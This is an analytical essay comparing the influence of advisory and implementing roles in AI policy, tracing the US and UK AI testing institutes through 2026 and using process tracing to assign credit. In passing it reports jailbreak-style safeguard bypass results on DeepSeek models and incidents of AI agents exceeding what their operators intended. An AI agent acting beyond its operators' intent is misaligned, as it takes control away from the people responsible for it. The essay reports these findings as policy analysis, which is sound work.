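Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, tried to measure how much purchasing officers and the organisations they buy for each affect the prices paid in Russian public procurement. They used records of 16 million purchases from 2011 to 2016, and software that sorted the contracts by their wording so that they could compare prices for nearly identical goods. Many officers work for several organisations, and many organisations use several officers. If a hospital's prices drop when it switches to a different officer, the officer is probably responsible. If the same officer gets worse prices at a school than at a hospital,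 the school is probably part of the reason.

Officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, about half from each. If the worst quarter of buyers became as good as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would spend about 12% less on purchasing, saving $10 billion a year. The better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. An officer can drive suppliers away without breaking any rule by asking for an odd specification or a large deposit. Similarly, an AI regulator might write a test that only one company can pass.

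Best and colleagues also found that how well a policy works can depend on who carries it out. For some goods and in some periods, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they supplied foreign goods. This rule cut prices by 12% among the least effective quarter of buyers, but by only 0.7% among the most effective quarter. The likely reason is that the least effective buyers had attracted few bidders, so they gained more from a rule that encouraged local firms to compete. An adviser who recommended the rule based on its average effect would have misjudged its effect in many offices.

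In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Fenizia (2022) studied the offices of Italy's social security agency, which process claims for pensions, unemployment benefit and other payments. Managers move between offices, and in the main offices an anti-corruption law forces them to move every five years. Fenizia compared how many claims each office processed per worker before and after these moves, adjusting for the difficulty of the claims. Replacing an average manager with one who was one standard deviation better, or better than about five in six managers, raised productivity by 10%.

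Most of the gain came from offices keeping up their output with fewer staff. Managers could rarely fire anyone, and a hiring freeze limited recruitment, but some older workers retired when a good manager arrived. Anecdotes suggest that good managers gave the most prestigious tasks to more productive junior staff. The quality of decisions didn't fall. Fenizia estimated that moving the best managers to the largest and most productive offices would raise the agency's output by at least 6.9%, with no new staff.

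Claims processing is unusually mechanical, and in less mechanical work the evidence about managers is mixed. Janke and colleagues, cited by Fenizia, found that chief executives made no systematic difference to the performance of large public hospitals in Britain. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) examines a Chilean reform meant to improve the performance of public managers. The 2022 version reported that hospital deaths fell by about 8% after the reform. Younger chief executives who had studied management had replaced older doctors who hadn't, and deaths fell only where the new executives had those qualifications. The higher salaries and performance pay that came with the reform didn't explain the fall. So a government that wants better AI testing might gain more from choosing a good head for the testing institute than from adding more rules.

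### Working for a president one didn't vote for

Officials' politics can also affect their work. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched the personnel records of American federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with each president but civil servants stayed, so at any time many civil servants were working for a president from the other party.

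The researchers then looked at officers who manage government contracts. When the presidency changes hands, an officer who was on the president's side can end up on the other side while doing the same job, so the researchers could compare the same officer's work under different presidents. Officers at odds with the president oversaw contracts with larger cost overruns and longer delays. In a 2021 working paper, Spenkuch and colleagues estimated that these overruns were 8% above the average overrun. If a $1 million contract normally ran $100,000 over budget, it would run $108,000 over with such an officer, which adds less than 1% to the total cost.

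Spenkuch and colleagues think the officers were less motivated, not sabotaging anyone. The work of AI safety staff who disagree with the government they serve might suffer in the same way, even if they follow every instruction honestly. But the effect on total cost is small, and party registration is a rough measure of how an official feels about a particular programme. For example, a tester who voted against the president might work harder than ever if the president leaves the testing programme alone.

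### Side by side

| Study | What changed or differed | What the researchers measured | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | | | |
| Hjort and colleagues | Mayors heard evidence about tax reminders | Whether the municipality sent reminders | Up 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% |
| Vivalt and Coville | Estimated effects were 1 point higher | Share of real funds for the programme | Up 7.1 percentage points |
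| Vivalt and colleagues | A local expert backed the programme | Estimated effect that policymakers would give up | 5.4 percentage points |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | The city already sent the letter | Whether the city kept the tested change | 67%, compared with 12% for new letters |
| **Implementation** | | | |
| Bandiera and colleagues | Officers got more autonomy | Prices of ordinary goods | Down 8% to 9% |
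| Best and colleagues | Different officers and organisations bought the same goods | Variation in prices | They accounted for 39% |
| Fenizia | The manager was one standard deviation better | Claims processed per worker | Up 10% |
| Otero and Muñoz | A reform changed who ran hospitals | Hospital deaths | Down about 8% |
| Spenkuch and colleagues | The president came from the other party | Cost overruns | 8% above the average overrun |

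These figures can't be ranked, even though several are close to 10, because they are in different units. One is a 10-point rise in the chance that a municipality adopts a policy, and another is a 10% rise in the number of claims an office processes. The Russian figure of 39% is the share of existing price differences associated with the buyers, not the effect of changing anything. Fenizia's results include both a share and an effect. Managers explained only 9% of the variation in productivity, although a good manager raised productivity by 10%, because the offices differed so much for other reasons.

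Converting both effects into money doesn't make them much easier to compare either. The Brazilian instructor told mayors that reminders raise tax payments by about 12%. If that is right, a 10.3-point rise in adoption increases expected local tax revenue by about 1.2%. Local taxes make up only about 6% of a typical municipality's revenue, so total revenue rises by less than 0.1%. In Punjab, ordinary goods take up 53% of a typical office's budget, so a 9% price cut saves almost 5% of the budget. By this measure, implementation seems to have about sixty times the effect of advice, but the instructor spent 45 minutes with each group of mayors, while the officers worked under the new rules for a year. The reminder policy also covered a whole municipality, with an average of about 21,000 people, while each officer bought supplies for one office.

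The comparison groups also differ. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard the evidence with mayors who didn't, so their study doesn't show how much more a good adviser achieves than an average one. If any competent instructor could have run the Brazilian session, the one who ran it personally made almost no difference, even though the session worked. Fenizia compared managers with one another, which is much closer to what a job applicant wants to know.

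It isn't clear whether implementing or advising should get the credit for the result in Punjab. The researchers asked officers there what would help, took their proposals to the provincial government and negotiated the changes, and the finance department then told the auditors what they could demand. So the 9% saving came from advice to senior officials about how much discretion to give junior ones. The Chilean reform was also a decision by people at the top about who should run things lower down.

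### From printing paper to AI models

A purchasing officer clearly should buy the paper the school asked for as cheaply as possible, but nobody knows the right compute threshold for a safety law. An AI testing team that doubled the number of models it tested per employee might have become more efficient, or it might have stopped looking for the dangers that take longest to find. AI companies also have much more access to presidents than sellers of printing paper do.

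These differences have mixed implications. When Vivalt and Coville showed people new results about a programme, those who knew less about it generally changed their estimates more. A minister who has never thought about AI might therefore be easier to persuade about it than a minister who has spent a career on tax policy would be about tax. But the American cities abandoned most of the new letters they tried, which is a bad sign for advice that requires a government to start something new. For implementers, the lack of an agreed method could make individuals differ more than they do in a benefits office, where everyone follows the same procedure, and it makes that variation much harder to measure.

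In one experiment listed by DellaVigna and colleagues, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen gave AI training to 301 Pakistani deputy ministers and measured their support for using AI in policy. But supporting the use of AI is very different from deciding to regulate it, and an adviser on AI safety usually wants a decision.

A direct test of advice to heads of government would need more leaders than exist. Researchers would need about 340 leaders who got the advice and 340 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Brazilian one, even if every invited leader turned up. They could more easily study people in implementing jobs. A testing institute could give several teams the same model, randomly assign each team to tight or loose supervision, and count the known dangers each team found.

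## Which influence survives a change of leadership

American cities mostly kept the tested changes that fitted a routine they already had. National AI policy is harder to preserve, because a new leader may be determined to undo what the last one started. People who favour implementing jobs argue that agencies and procedures outlast presidents, while advisers lose their influence when their leader goes. Opponents usually reply that a hostile president can empty an agency without closing it. The governing party has changed in both the United States and Britain since 2023, and the results give each side some support.

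### The order ended and the institute stayed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later. The order gave a lot of testing work to NIST, the institute's parent agency, but didn't mention the institute. The Commerce Department set up the institute under powers that NIST already had. NIST lists draft guidance for developers and a joint test with the British institute among its work in 2024.

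Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had been in force for 448 days. The duty to report tests of very large models depended on the order and ended with it. Commerce had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have given the duty a stronger legal basis, but never finished it. A president can revoke an order immediately, whereas an agency that wants to repeal a finished regulation usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court. If the staff implementing the order had finished the regulation sooner, the advisers' most important idea might have lasted another year or more.

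Revoking the order took away many of the institute's tasks but didn't abolish it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office, and the institute tested it within a week. A former State Department official who led AI diplomacy recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. The testers kept their skills through the change of president, but for a while nobody outside the government could benefit from them.

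In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described it in the title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The institute's mission now emphasised "demonstrable risks" and comparisons with foreign models. The institute had already been testing for national security risks, so much of its technical work could continue under the new description.

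The center then published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models (NIST, 2025). DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. An administration worried about China could clearly use these findings. The center probably survived partly because its existing skills could serve the new president's aims.

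### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center. He was out within days, and there are two accounts of why.

The Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, reported that Burns was already director when he was asked to resign, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal fight with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a report in the conservative Daily Signal, gave a milder account, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall instead, and an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. The Daily Signal first wrote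 that Burns would leave the center, then corrected the story.

The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started and whether the White House or the department made the decision. The Daily Signal's sources gave no reason for the change, so they don't contradict the Post's explanation. Later references to a director removed after four days mostly rely on the Post's reporting and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. If the Post is right, Burns's past employer mattered more than technical skill, even though the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model at the time.

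Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so there was little reason to doubt his loyalty, but he left after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in early November.

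### The halt in publication

Between Fall's arrival and his resignation, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, Trump's new order on testing frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who told the center to pause. The center could keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the new order gave other agencies work the center was already doing.

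On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He praised the center's reports on security flaws in Chinese models and asked the two men to let it publish "to the extent possible". Lutnick, whose department contains the center, only got a copy. According to a later report, Lutnick had invited both men around April to help manage the center, which would help explain why Budd addressed the letter to them.

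The center quickly resumed some publication. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July and rated the Chinese model as probably the most capable model with publicly downloadable weights when it came out in June. Six days later the center and the British institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3, released in August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. ABC News's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

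The reports published after the halt were about Chinese models, though, with American ones included mainly for comparison. The most capable models are American, so a government that publishes only its tests of foreign rivals can warn businesses about a weaker product while saying nothing about a stronger one.

Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to study whether the models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why recent reports had dropped the subject. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover its abilities, safeguards and security but not propaganda. Whoever got this task into the plan saw part of it lapse in about a year, although the president was the same and no one had revoked the text.

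### Independence or a seat nearer the president

On 12 October The Information reported, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House from the center, by then called CAISSI, its third name. They would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

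On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They may have been describing the October plan in operation, or a weaker version of it. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to question because no document sets out who can order a change to a test report.

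Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please AI companies. This fear is reasonable because Cairncross had helped impose the June halt and was now to supervise the people it affected. Others quoted in the same story hope that being near the president will bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

They are hopeful because the center's independence had achieved so little. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 Transformer article, reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it off the market. Fall was briefed on the model's abilities, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials, business leaders and David Sacks. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which wants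 more government work on AI safety. Even so, the article is awkward for defenders of the old arrangement, because it suggests that an independent center could run a good test and still be ignored.

The promised benefits haven't clearly arrived. The center's annual allocation was still $10 million in November, about an eighth of the British institute's budget by the Associated Press's estimate. On 19 November, less than six weeks after the reported plan, the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Cairncross was one of the two people who were supposed to give the testers access. His successor may value the testers' work, but they will have to earn the new director's trust.

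A published result that embarrassed a large American company would be a better sign of which reading is right. If the center can still publish one, it has kept most of its independence despite its closeness to the White House. If officials act on such results privately, the move may still reduce risk, but outsiders won't be able to tell.

### Britain's easier transition

The British institute has worked under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak created it in November 2023, and it kept its budget and testing role after Labour beat his Conservative government in July 2024. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Ministers said it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech and gave it a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. Andy Burnham, also from Labour, succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and moved the institute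 closer to his own office.

The advisers changed more often. Jade Leung replaced Matt Clifford, then left within fourteen months, with no successor ready. The institute also changed leaders. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, became its interim director in September 2025. So a change of director doesn't by itself explain why the American center did worse.

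Money explains some of the difference between the British and American institutes. In July, Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. An institute that companies and other agencies find useful has more people who will defend it.

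But the British institute faced a much easier change of government. Labour came to power promising binding rules for the most powerful models, so its ministers had good reason to keep a body that could examine those models, whereas Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order. Britain shows that a testing institute can survive a change of party when the new government wants its work. Nobody yet knows whether the British institute would survive a prime minister who thought AI safety was a way of holding back British business.

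### What a law can protect

Neither institute began with a law of its own. In Washington, the center's duties come mostly from orders, plans and the commerce secretary's instructions, so the next secretary can change them. Members of Congress have proposed several fixes. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) includes a title on standards, testing and evaluations. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved in June, would write the center's role into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a draft that has not been introduced, would authorise $100 million and have the center license the private organisations that audit AI models.

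A law would make it harder to abolish the center, but the history of Cairncross's own office shows that it would not keep the center's experts or policies in place. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director by law in January 2021, and the office still exists because of that law. But by June 2026 morale there had fallen badly and two senior policy staff, Thomas Lind and Alexandra Seymour, had left, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026). The president then replaced the director.

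Offices without a statute are even more fragile. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the new body has no statutory authority. A later president could ignore it from the first day. For testers, a law would be useful if it imposed specific duties, such as publishing each evaluation within a fixed time unless an official certifies in writing that doing so would reveal a security secret. A law saying only that the center "may" publish would have made no difference in June.

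### Budgets and people who are hard to replace

A budget line gives some protection because Congress has to renew it and can ask how the money was spent. The American center's protection is weaker than it looks. Congress allowed "up to" $10 million, which permits spending less. About a third of this year's money is a temporary loan, which will run out unless someone replaces it. The center can't easily offer a researcher a five-year project on that basis.

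Expertise protects influence in a different way, because a leader who wants fast assessments of new models has to keep the people who can produce them. When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, the two institutes published an assessment within a week, which few other government bodies could have done. But these experts can also leave, and because their skills are scarce, they can find other jobs more easily.

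Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, worked on evaluations at the center under both Biden and Trump. Transformer called him the center's head of AI safety in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, then appointed him to its board. He remains a senior technical adviser to the government but has withdrawn from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. This was the proper way to handle the conflict of interest, but it left the center without a famous employee's help with its main job.

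### Civil service protection and Schedule Policy/Career

Most career federal employees can't be fired just because a new president dislikes their work. Once past a probationary period, usually a year, they generally get notice, a chance to reply and an appeal to an independent board. Political appointees have no such protection, and employees in their first few days have practically none.

Trump has tried to narrow this protection for people whose work shapes policy. In October 2020 he created a category called Schedule F, whose members would lose their usual appeal rights. Biden abolished it by order three months later, before agencies had moved many people into it, and in April 2024 his personnel office added a regulation to make the category harder to bring back. On 20 January 2025 Trump revived Schedule F as Schedule Policy/Career. His order declared parts of Biden's regulation inoperative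 at once, but his personnel office still took more than a year to write a new rule, which it issued in February 2026 and which took effect on 9 March.

The personnel office estimated that the new category would cover about 50,000 jobs, or 2% of the federal workforce. Nobody moves into it until the president decides which positions it includes. People in the category are still meant to be hired on merit and to stay when the president changes, but their agency can dismiss them much more easily. Unions have challenged the policy in court.

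An engineer who runs hacking tests fits the category less obviously than an official who drafts regulations or guidance. More influential staff would then have less job security. A civil servant who chooses a compute threshold or advises the secretary would be easier to remove than one who carries out tests designed by somebody else. This weakens a standard argument for career posts, that civil servants can safely give unwelcome advice because they will outlast the person receiving it.

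Schedule Policy/Career also shows that a regulation can take longer to undo than an executive order. Biden cancelled an order with one signature, but Trump's officials took almost fourteen months to replace Biden's regulation.

### Texts, institutions, methods and people

The formula in the opening section treated a change as if it worked fully for *T* years and then stopped. Most of the changes here faded instead. If *wₖ* is the share of the change still working in year *k*, a better measure is

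*T = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …*

Biden's reporting duty had a *T* of at most about 1.2, since the order lasted 448 days. If the American institute did all of its original job in its first year, 60% in its second and 40% in its third, its *T* would be 2.0 after three years. These shares are invented, and someone who cared only about public warnings on American models would choose a lower share for the third year.

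Presidential orders lasted least well of the texts, but parts of Biden's order survived elsewhere. It had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the Trump administration kept those posts in new instructions in April 2025. It also kept the council of these officers, but with different members. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* found that 89% of members under Trump had come from another government job, compared with 19% under Biden. California used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model in a safety law signed in September 2025. The White House staff who put that number in the order may have had more lasting influence through a state legislature than through the president they advised.

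The best evidence in favour of advising is that both testing institutions lasted. Leaders created them on advice that took months, and they were still running after those leaders and most of their advisers had gone. But the American institution survived with a large loss of control over leadership and publication, and the advisers who helped start it had no say in who ran it three years later.

Methods have survived changes of leadership well. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reused the 32-step simulated attack that the British institute had used on Mythos in April. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Using the same test let readers compare models tested months apart, even though NIST's center, CAISI, had changed directors in between.

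The center also puts models on a common scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. Even an unsympathetic new director has a reason to keep the scale, because dropping it would lose the comparison with every earlier model. Other governments can also keep a method in use. The international network that the American institute helped found in 2024 dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name, but its ten members still publish shared advice on testing, including NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

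This favours implementing jobs, but a method can outlast its inventor and still have no effect on policy if nobody with power looks at the results. The surviving tests of Chinese models helped an administration that already wanted to show those models' flaws. There is much less evidence that surviving tests changed what it did about American models.

**People** lasted the shortest time in the White House. David Sacks stepped back from his full-time role in early 2026, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as carrying on their agenda. Their departures came well before any election, so an adviser can't count on staying for even a full presidential term. An adviser's agenda can survive if a colleague shares it, but then the colleague has some of the later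 influence.

Technical staff generally stayed longer, though the cases of Burns and Fall show that running a technical body is a political job when the president cares who does it. Some people stayed by moving from advising to implementing, as Henry de Zoete did when he went from being Sunak's adviser to director of the British institute.

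## Whether AI policy outcomes can be credited to particular staff

Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations ended up in a California law, but public documents don't make clear whether a White House official or somebody at RAND proposed it. This uncertainty matters to anyone choosing between jobs, because a lasting result counts in favour of a job only if the person in that job helped to cause it.

### Who has written about these jobs

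Geoffrey Irving's exit post, *Reflections on AISI*, is unusual because it connects a named person to a particular text, the Seoul Commitments. Of the institute's other behind-the-scenes influence, Irving writes only "I assure you it is happening". Ilott and Leung were the institute's director and chief technology officer when they reviewed its early work in *Our First Year*, so they were assessing themselves. Dean Ball's interviews give much more detail about how he worked, but they include only his account, and the agencies he negotiated with may remember it differently. Career guides such as those from 80,000 Hours compare types of job, but they rely mostly on judgement and examples, and their publishers want people to apply.

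Journalists have been best at uncovering conflicts, such as the removal of Collin Burns, usually through anonymous sources who had taken a side. When they assess success, they tend to look at organisations. For example, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Academic work has a similar focus. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, describes what the British, American and Japanese institutes have in common, including their lack of regulatory powers, but doesn't estimate what any employee achieved.

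The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee scheduled Irving to answer questions at two o'clock on 13 October 2026, policy chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta at three, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, at four (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). Five weeks later, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called the institute's work "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, any duty to report incidents or any power to stop a release.

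Those gaps show the limits of three years of good testing, but they are poor evidence about the institute's advice because the public doesn't know which of the ten its staff had asked ministers to close. If they had asked for all ten, they were persistent advisers with little influence. If they had asked for none, the gaps are no evidence of whether ministers listen to them.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the British institute "highly effective" because it found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, produced testing tools that nonprofits adopted, and drew talented people into government for less than they could earn elsewhere. These are real outputs, but companies' own testers might have found some of the same vulnerabilities. The paper also says that ten other countries set up similar bodies, partly in recognition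 of the institute's success. The dates don't fit that explanation for the American institute, which was announced in the same month that the British one opened, before either had a track record.

None of these sources compares what officials achieve by implementing programmes with what they achieve by advising.

### The evaluation of the British institute

The best chance of something more rigorous was an official evaluation by the institute's former parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) announced in its evaluation strategy that it had commissioned a study of the institute's first two years, with findings due by early 2026. The evaluators were to examine how well the institute had matured and its early effect on research, AI safety as a scientific field and international agreement.

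DSIT doesn't appear to have published the findings. The department's abolition may have delayed them, but they were due several months earlier. DSIT had promised "timely publication" of its evaluations. It also had money for them, since it expected to spend roughly 1% to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluation, with a lower share for expensive programmes. Even 1% of the institute's £66 million would be £660,000 a year.

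A business case for the institute would also help, because it would record what officials told ministers the institute would achieve and what they expected to happen without it. DSIT's investment committee reviewed business cases for investments above £40 million, so one probably exists, but no copy seems to be public.

The evaluation might not have established much anyway. DSIT acknowledged that it often struggles to determine what would have happened without a programme, that benefits can take decades to appear, and that many people contribute to the same breakthrough. It was also evaluating an organisation, so a finding that the institute had improved international agreement on AI safety wouldn't show whether a tester or a negotiator deserved the credit, or whether the next person on the shortlist would have done as well.

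### Process tracing

Researchers can use process tracing to test a claim about a single event when they can't run an experiment. They break the claim into steps, work out what documents or dates each step should have left behind, and look for them. They do the same for rival explanations.

A hoop test checks for something that must be true if a claim is true. For example, an adviser who changed a text must have seen it before it was final. If the adviser arrived a week later, the claim is false. Arriving in time proves very little, because many other people were also there.

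A smoking gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a draft in which the crucial phrase first appears in the adviser's comments. According to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, passing the test strongly supports the claim without quite ruling out other explanations, while failing only weakens it. Officials may have lost the draft, for example, or agreed the phrase by phone.

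The two tests are unequal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher is 50% confident that the adviser changed the text. If the claim is true, the adviser was certainly in post in time, and if it is false, there is a 70% chance that they were. Confirming the date raises the researcher's confidence only to 59%, while a date that doesn't fit reduces it to zero. Suppose instead that the researcher looks for the marked-up draft, which has a 30% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Finding the draft raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 97%, while failing to find it lowers that confidence only to 41%.

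Andy Burnham's warning about AI on 30 November 2026 is a useful case for testing claims of credit, because many of the dates are public. He read MPs a letter dated 29 November. The claim that this letter persuaded him to make AI a priority fails a hoop test, because he told MPs he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). By the afternoon of 30 November, Downing Street had four principles, a new cabinet committee and a plan for international standards. Officials could hardly have produced all of this overnight in response to a four-page letter.

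The institute's staff may still have influenced Burnham earlier. He said he had taken "considerable advice", and the letter may have repeated what they had been telling him for weeks. But the committee behind *Guardrails for growth* may also deserve some credit. Its chair, Liam Byrne, noted that the report had already set out many of the same principles. It came out 12 days before the hearing and called for independent checks and incident reporting, so it could have had an influence. Both ideas were common by then, though, so proof would have to be something like a Downing Street paper that took its wording from the report.

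### The Seoul wording

Irving started work in April 2024 and the Seoul Commitments came out on 21 May, so he had time to affect them. He wrote that somebody asked him for "input into the wording", but he didn't say that the negotiators accepted any particular change.

Irving can't be credited with the commitments' central idea of thresholds for severe risk. Anthropic published a policy built on that idea in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, before Irving arrived at the institute from DeepMind the following April. The British government had also asked companies to explain their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. Irving could still have made the idea more precise or prevented a technical mistake.

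To learn more about Irving's influence, a researcher would need the draft from before he arrived, his comments on it, and the reply from whoever was negotiating with the companies. A request under Britain's freedom of information law might produce some of this, but officials can withhold papers about policy-making or foreign relations if they judge that secrecy serves the public better than disclosure. Otherwise the papers should reach the National Archives after about 20 years, around 2044.

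Even a complete set of drafts would show only Irving's influence on the text. The commitments are voluntary, so crediting him with reducing risk would also require showing that a company delayed a model or improved a safeguard because of the words he changed, and the evidence for that would be inside the company.

### The European threshold

The EU's increase in its threshold for general-purpose models from 10²² to 10²³ operations is much better documented, because anyone can read both the draft and the final guidelines. Someone might claim that safety staff in the AI Office were responsible for the change, which would be a claim about influence through implementation.

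The AI Act itself might seem to explain the number. Its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

*C = 6 × N × D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. With a billion parameters, 10²² operations corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10²³ to about 17 trillion. Either could pass for "a large amount", so the Act narrowed the choice but left somebody to make it.

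The AI Office prepared the guidelines, so its staff had the opportunity to influence the change from 10²² to 10²³. That opportunity is necessary for the claim to be true but doesn't prove it, because others had one too. Companies responded to a public consultation between the two versions, and other parts of the Commission could comment before it adopted the text. A note from the safety unit recommending 10²³, with reasons that reappear in the final guidelines, would come close to proving that the unit was responsible. An internal message showing that the unit argued for 10²² and was overruled would disprove it. EU law lets people request such documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect its decision-making.

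| Evidence | Seoul wording | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | Public | Public |
| Earlier draft | Apparently not public | Public |
| Account by a named official | Irving's exit post | None in the published documents |
| Internal comments on the drafts | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |
| Evidence that companies acted differently | Mostly inside the companies | Mostly inside the companies |

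Neither case links a named person to a visible change, because the text shows no change in the adviser's case and the officials behind the European change are unnamed. It is also unclear whether the European change deserves credit. Raising the threshold spared small developers some paperwork but removed some models from the rules, and a safety-minded official may have argued against it.

Researchers can't trace who chose the American threshold for "covered frontier models" because the number is classified.

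### Why the stories people tell are a poor sample

As with the British civil servant's 95% estimate, advisers can easily take credit for something the leader would have done anyway. They may do so sincerely, because they remember making the recommendation and then seeing it happen. A department could reduce this bias with little effort by asking ministers to write down what they intend to do before they read the advice. After a hundred decisions, officials would have a rough count of how often ministers changed their minds. Ministers might dislike the exercise, and some would write "undecided" every time, though that answer would also be informative.

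Several advisers can also take full credit for the same decision. Suppose three groups warn a prime minister about AI, and each has an independent 60% chance of persuading him. Together they have a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³). With only two groups the chance would still be 84%, so each group adds only about ten percentage points. All three may believe that they were responsible, and a researcher who believed them all would conclude that advising was several times more valuable than it was.

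Implementers have the opposite problem, because their choices go on record without their names. In September 2026, the minister told Parliament that the institute's tests had found that the length of hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Somebody chose those tasks and decided what "reliably" meant, but the minister credited only the institute. The letter to Burnham, by contrast, came from two named directors. A collection of stories about influential people will therefore include more directors and advisers than testers, even if the testers mattered just as much.

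Secrecy hides failures more than successes, because a government has much more reason to publicise a danger its testers caught than one they missed. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether the institute had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reproduces ministers' answers. If outsiders don't know which models the institute tested, they can't work out how often its tests missed something. The secrecy isn't total, since Narayan's September statement listed the institute among the organisations that had reported incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended.

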